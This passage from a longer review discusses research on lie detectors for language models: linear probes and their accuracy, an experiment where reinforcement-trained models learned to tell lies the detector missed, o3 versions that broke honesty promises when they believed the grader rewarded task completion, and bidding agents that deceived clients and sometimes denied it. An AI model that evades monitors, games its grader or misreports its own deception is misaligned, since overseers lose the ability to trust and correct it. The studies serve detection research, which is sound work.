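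In *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, Neel Nanda (2026) opposes a taboo on research into training with tools that read a model's internal activity. All training rewards some imperfect measure of what developers want, and Nanda sees no fundamental reason to exclude measures of internal activity. They might reveal what is hard to judge from behaviour, such as whether a model behaved well only because it knew someone was watching. Nanda also questions how much developers would lose by training against a lie detector, since he does not trust any existing one, even as a test. If they train against one fixed detector, they may be able to build another that works on the finished model.

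Others favour using some detectors in training and holding the rest back for testing. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* (2026) tentatively recommends this because behaving well may be easier for a model than evading several different detectors at once. "CoT" stands for chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before its answer. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy* also argues that some measures are more useful in training and others in reserve. The choice matters because training with a lie detector can lead a model either to be honest or to evade the detector, as Cundy and Gleave (2025) found in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*.

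Using several detectors helps against sincere error only if some of them check facts, since a model that is wrong about itself could pass any number of tests that read its beliefs. Developers worried about the self-deception Trivers described could train on checks of conduct, which penalise lies and sincere mistakes alike, and keep belief-reading tools for testing. If a model misbehaved, they could use those tools to help determine whether it had known what it was doing.

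## What happens when language models are trained with lie detectors

When Cundy and Gleave trained language models with a lie detector, some became honest and others learned to lie without setting it off. The outcome depended largely on what share of lies the detector caught. Detectors for AI models are already much better than human listeners at recognising the kinds of lie researchers used to build them, but they often miss other kinds.

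### How a detector reads a model's internal activity

A language model processes text in short pieces called tokens. At each token, every layer of the network produces a list of thousands of numbers, its activations, which later layers use to predict the next token. The most common detector, a linear probe, multiplies each number from one layer by a fixed weight and adds up the results:

score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ.

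Here the a's are the activations and the w's are the weights. Researchers record a model's activations during honest and deceptive answers, then look for weights that give the deceptive answers higher scores. They then pick a cut-off score, often one that flags only 1% of the model's answers to ordinary requests.

A probe might catch a lie that nobody could recognise from its wording. In *The Geometry of Lies*, Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) studied models that denied knowing the answers to hazardous questions. One model gave the reply "I do not know the answer" 78 times as a lie and 112 times honestly. The researchers built a detector by comparing a model's activations on questions it could answer with those on questions nobody could answer, putting the same denial after each. The detector separated lies from identical honest denials on two of the four models, and narrowly on a third.

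Other detectors don't use activations. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) compared probes with two such detectors. One uses the model's answers to unrelated yes-or-no questions asked after a suspected lie, and the other is a second language model that reads the first one's written reasoning.

### How accurate the detectors are

Researchers often report a detector's AUROC, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen lie a higher score than a randomly chosen honest answer. AUROC is 50% for guessing and 100% for a perfect detector. Human listeners would score about 57%, assuming that the apparent honesty of lies and truths follows two bell curves separated by Bond and DePaulo's d′ of .24.

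Detectors usually do much better than that, but their accuracy falls when the lies change. Anthropic trained models to recognise some types of lies and tested them on others. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) tested probes on two unfamiliar sets of lies. Cooney and colleagues compared prompted lies with lies instilled by further training. The table gives the AUROC in each case.

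| Detectors | Familiar or prompted lies | Unfamiliar or trained lies |
|---|---|---|
| Models trained by Anthropic | 95% | 70–75% |
| Best probes in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* | 100% | 72% |
| Probes and unrelated questions, Cooney and colleagues | 87–93% | 62–75% |

A detector can be good at ranking lies above honest answers and still miss many lies when false alarms must be rare. Al Zami and colleagues evaluated six detectors with cut-offs that flagged 1% of honest answers, and none caught more than 47% of the lies on any model. An earlier team had reported catching at least 96% of lies at the same false-alarm rate. Cooney and colleagues found a discrepancy in how that team's code set the cut-off, and correcting it reduced the share caught to 73.2%.

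Many probes seem to respond to something that tends to accompany lying, rather than to lying itself. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) gave a model sums to solve and told it how to format the answer. They then compared a wrong answer that followed the formatting instruction with a correct answer that broke it. All but one of the earlier probes they tested usually scored the correct answer as more dishonest. A probe built on Cundy and Gleave's data ranked the two correctly only 3% of the time, although it did well on several other tests. Every earlier probe failed at least one test. A new probe passed them all, but von Klinski and colleagues had chosen its examples to remove the confusions they were testing for.

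*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) reports the strongest recent results, using probes built on 163,016 varied conversations. The best probe reached an AUROC of 98.7% at spotting when an AI agent was secretly pursuing a task its user had not requested. In another test, two models denied having a hidden goal that only one of them had. The probe flagged 94% of the false denials and 3% of the true ones. On eight models with hidden goals, seven of them from Cooney and colleagues, AUROC ranged from 63% to 99.7%.

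Even the weaker detectors separate lies from truths much better than human listeners do. Human listeners catch 47% of lies and wrongly flag 39% of truths, a gap of eight percentage points. A detector that catches the same share of lies but wrongly flags only 1% of truths has a gap of 46 points, which makes looking sincere far more valuable.

### Cundy and Gleave's experiment

Cundy and Gleave assembled about 65,000 questions, each with an honest and a deceptive answer. In one example, an assistant for a smartphone app has a log showing that the app recommended unsuitable content to under-age users. The company's finance chief asks whether anything unusual has happened. The honest answer describes the incident, while the deceptive one denies that there was one.

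The experiment imitates a problem in ordinary training. People who rate answers may prefer a pleasing lie because they cannot tell that it is false, and having experts check every answer is expensive. A lie detector could pick out the answers that experts should review. Cundy and Gleave built theirs on 5% of the examples, with the truth known, and used it to label the rest:

- A lie that the detector missed was worth 2.
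- A truthful answer was worth 1.
- A lie that the detector caught was worth −1.

These values determined how often simulated raters chose one answer over the other. The raters preferred an undetected lie to the truth about 73% of the time, so the scheme rewarded undetected lies more than honesty, as careless raters would.

The main experiments trained a version of Llama with eight billion parameters, using two methods. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) takes fixed pairs of answers and makes the preferred one more likely. GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, lets the model explore by writing eight answers to each question. A second network, trained on the raters' choices, scores the answers, and training makes those that score above the group's average more likely. GRPO also penalises the model for moving too far from its starting point, which here was a fairly honest version of the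 same model.

With GRPO, over 85% of answers were deceptive once the detector's hit rate fell below roughly 70–75%. DPO kept deception under 25% at realistic hit rates, and deception increased only gradually as the detector got worse. The table shows three of the trained models.

| Training method | Detector's hit rate | Deceptive answers |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

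The original Llama model gave deceptive answers to 22% of the test questions, so DPO did not make it much more or less honest.

The strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model mattered most when the detector was mediocre. At a hit rate of about 70%, a strong penalty brought deception close to zero, while a weak one left about 90% of answers deceptive. At a hit rate of about 90%, the penalty's strength made much less difference. Cundy and Gleave doubt that developers of the largest models could rely on a strong penalty, since current methods for training reasoning models use increasingly weak ones.

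A more efficient scoring network led to more deception. With that network, the deception rate was about 25% when the detector's hit rate was 88%, and about 90% when the hit rate was 70%. More capable models might likewise need better detectors to keep them honest, though experiments with three sizes of Llama showed no clear trend.

Developers can raise a detector's hit rate by accepting more false alarms. Cundy and Gleave's detector caught about 68% of lies when it flagged 0.1% of honest answers, and 91% when it flagged 1%. In the main experiment, false alarms only wasted the experts' time, because an honest answer kept its value of 1 after review. In a preliminary variant without experts, any flagged answer, honest or not, was worth −1. Deception in that variant fell as the hit rate rose towards 90%, but increased again above that as false alarms became common. Severe punishment has the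 same drawback in the hunter's case.

### Why lying paid despite a high hit rate

The label values suggest that honesty should have won much more often. If h is the hit rate and every lie is equally likely to set off the detector, the average value of lying is

2 × (1 − h) − 1 × h = 2 − 3h.

Telling the truth is worth 1, so a lie is worth less on average whenever the detector catches more than a third of lies. With a detector that catches 57% of them, a lie would be worth only 0.29 on average, yet the GRPO model trained with that detector lied 93% of the time.

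The calculation fails because a model that explores can choose its lies. Suppose that a detector catches 80% of common lies and 30% of a rarer kind, and that one lie in five is of the rarer kind. Its overall hit rate is

0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 30% = 70%.

A model that told both kinds of lie in these proportions would average −0.1. One that told only the rarer kind would average 2 − 3 × 0.3 = 1.1, slightly more than an honest model. Cundy and Gleave's deceptive GRPO models evaded detection even more often, and the detector used in their training missed nearly all their lies. It still gave many of these lies higher scores than honest answers, so a stricter cut-off could have caught them but would have raised more false alarms.

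The human figure of 54% may have the same limitation, because experimenters assigned most of the lies behind it, whereas people usually choose what to lie about, when, and to whom. Someone who blushes when talking about money, for example, can avoid lying about it. If listeners disbelieved 43% of the lies people chose to tell, instead of 47%, the gap between how often they disbelieve lies and truths would shrink from eight points to four, halving the benefit of seeming sincere. The standard experiments would then make the pressure towards self-deception look stronger than it is.

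People probably cannot exploit this freedom as well as a language model can. The GRPO models received scores on about 150,000 answers. A person tells far fewer lies, and listeners who doubt him seldom say so. Belot and van de Ven's sellers chose whether to lie, but they could recommend only two colours, so they had little choice of a lie that suited them.

### What the experiment leaves open

Cundy and Gleave's detector read the original model's activations throughout training, so its score depended only on the text of the question and answer. If the trained model had come to believe its own false statements, neither the score nor the reward would have changed. The experiment therefore did not test self-deception, though it shows that training can produce honesty or something like a practised liar.

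The setting was also unlikely to produce self-deception, because the model would have had to disbelieve facts logged in its prompt. The results come from one set of questions and from small models that already had some honesty training, so the detector hit rate at which deception becomes dominant could be quite different with other questions or models.

One of Hollinsworth and colleagues' models shows how a sincere false denial might get past a detector. They trained it to recommend a fictional company's computers to business customers and to deny doing so. It behaved normally with other customers. The probe flagged 94% of the model's denials to business customers and 2% of honest answers. It also flagged only 2% of the same denials to other customers. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model "believes" it has no hidden goal when it talks to other customers. A developer who questioned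 it only in that setting would learn nothing about how it treats business customers. This false belief, if it is one, came from how the researchers built the model, not from pressure to pass a lie detector.

### Models that please the grader

Reward can also teach a model to do whatever it thinks will score well. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, examined versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. They trained copies of each version further on invented documents. In one set, the automatic grader rewarded finishing the task, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. In the other, the grader rewarded honesty, while the leadership wanted the task finished. The models then faced a programming task they could finish only by breaking a promise to be honest.

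An early version of o3 broke the promise 40% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 24% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For a later version, the figures were 87% and 9%, so the gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78. Over the training run, o3 also became more likely to do what the grader rewarded in some other coding and alignment tasks.

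The late model's written reasoning often made the choice explicit, which looks more like knowing opportunism than self-deception. If a model like this learned that a lie detector contributed to its score, it might be honest only when it expected the detector to be running. But this training didn't involve a lie detector, so the result does not show whether a detector that reads beliefs would lead such a model to believe its own false statements.

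### Agents that deny their own deception

Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Deception*, say they observed self-deception in AI agents. Their agents competed for contracts in 50 invented business scenarios. Each agent knew its true abilities, a client chose between the bids, and an auditor with access to all the facts counted false claims. After a session, each agent reviewed it and rewrote its own instructions once.

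Agents without explicit permission to deceive won 2–10% of contracts before this revision and 20–48% afterwards. They also made false claims in a larger share of their turns after the revision. But they had already made at least one false claim in 84–94% of sessions before it, so deception did not first appear through competition, although Ying and colleagues' title might suggest that it did.

Ying and colleagues then compared the agents' assessments of their own honesty with the auditor's. Agents that had revised their instructions without guidance, or with encouragement to be honest, admitted every case of deception that the auditor found. Among agents encouraged to deceive, Gemini admitted 67% of cases and Qwen 70%. These agents sometimes described their false claims as strategic necessities.

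This is weak evidence for Trivers's outcome. An agent encouraged to deceive may lie about having deceived, or use a narrower definition of deception than the auditor, which was itself a language model. The agents changed only their written instructions, not the underlying network, and no lie detector gave them a reason to be sincere. When they were only trying to win, they lied and then admitted it, as conscious liars would if they had nothing to fear from confessing.

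Self-reports have a more general limit. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) argues that a model's later account of an answer gives no privileged access to what caused it. The model may answer a follow-up question correctly without having used that knowledge in its original answer. Self-reports can still be informative. In Hollinsworth and colleagues' tests on hidden goals, a measure of how strongly each model leaned towards admitting a lie performed about as well as their most elaborate probe, with a median AUROC of 91%. But a model that sincerely misjudged itself would not be lying, so it would have no lie to admit.

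### Whether training changes beliefs or only answers

To test for self-deception, researchers need to know what a model believes, not just what it says. Cooney and colleagues give the example of a model trained to say that the sky is green. The model is lying only if it still believes otherwise. It might instead have come to believe the claim, or learned to produce the words as a reflex. Cooney and colleagues reviewed seven families of models that other researchers had trained to lie or hide something, and found limited evidence that these models held the beliefs they denied. In some cases where a detector appears to miss a lie, the model may therefore not have been lying.

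*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* points out that the better a model hides a belief, the harder it is to confirm that the model has it. One way round this is to choose beliefs that affect the model's other behaviour. Cooney and colleagues trained models to believe that the user was a woman and to deny knowing it. When asked to translate a sentence about a trip to the bakery into French, one of these models used feminine forms for the speaker, which showed that it was relying on the belief it denied.

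In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) measured how much different kinds of training change a model's beliefs. They used a truth probe, scaled so that 0 is the model's average score for false statements and 1 is its average for true ones. They also challenged the model on false claims and asked it questions whose answers depended on those claims. The table shows results for a large Llama model. The first two methods trained it to play historical figures, and the third trained it on bad medical advice, which is known to make models misbehave in unrelated areas.

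| Training | Shift towards "true" | Defended the false claim | Reasoned from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating a historical figure's answers | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| More intensive character training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Bad medical advice | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

For the historical figures, the false claims were errors of the period, such as the belief that a substance carries light through space. After the medical training, the largest shift was for claims that denied or praised historical atrocities, which the training had not mentioned.

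Imitation mostly produced models that acted as if they believed the false claims but soon gave them up when challenged. This fits the view that standard fine-tuning shapes what a model does more than what it believes. The other two methods show that training can also change beliefs, as do the invented documents that Højmark and colleagues used to change what o3 believed about its grader. But even the largest shift covered less than a third of the distance between false and true.

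Sturgeon and colleagues did not use a lie detector in training. A test for Trivers's outcome would combine their measurements with Cundy and Gleave's rewards, using a detector that reads the model's activations throughout training. A control copy of the model would get the same rewards without the detector. The test would also need truth probes that were not used in training, since the model might learn to evade one probe without changing its beliefs. The most telling measure would be the model's choices in tasks where acting on the false claim leads to a worse result. A model that had deceived itself would still act on the false claim in those tasks, whereas one that had only learned to hide its lies would use the truth.
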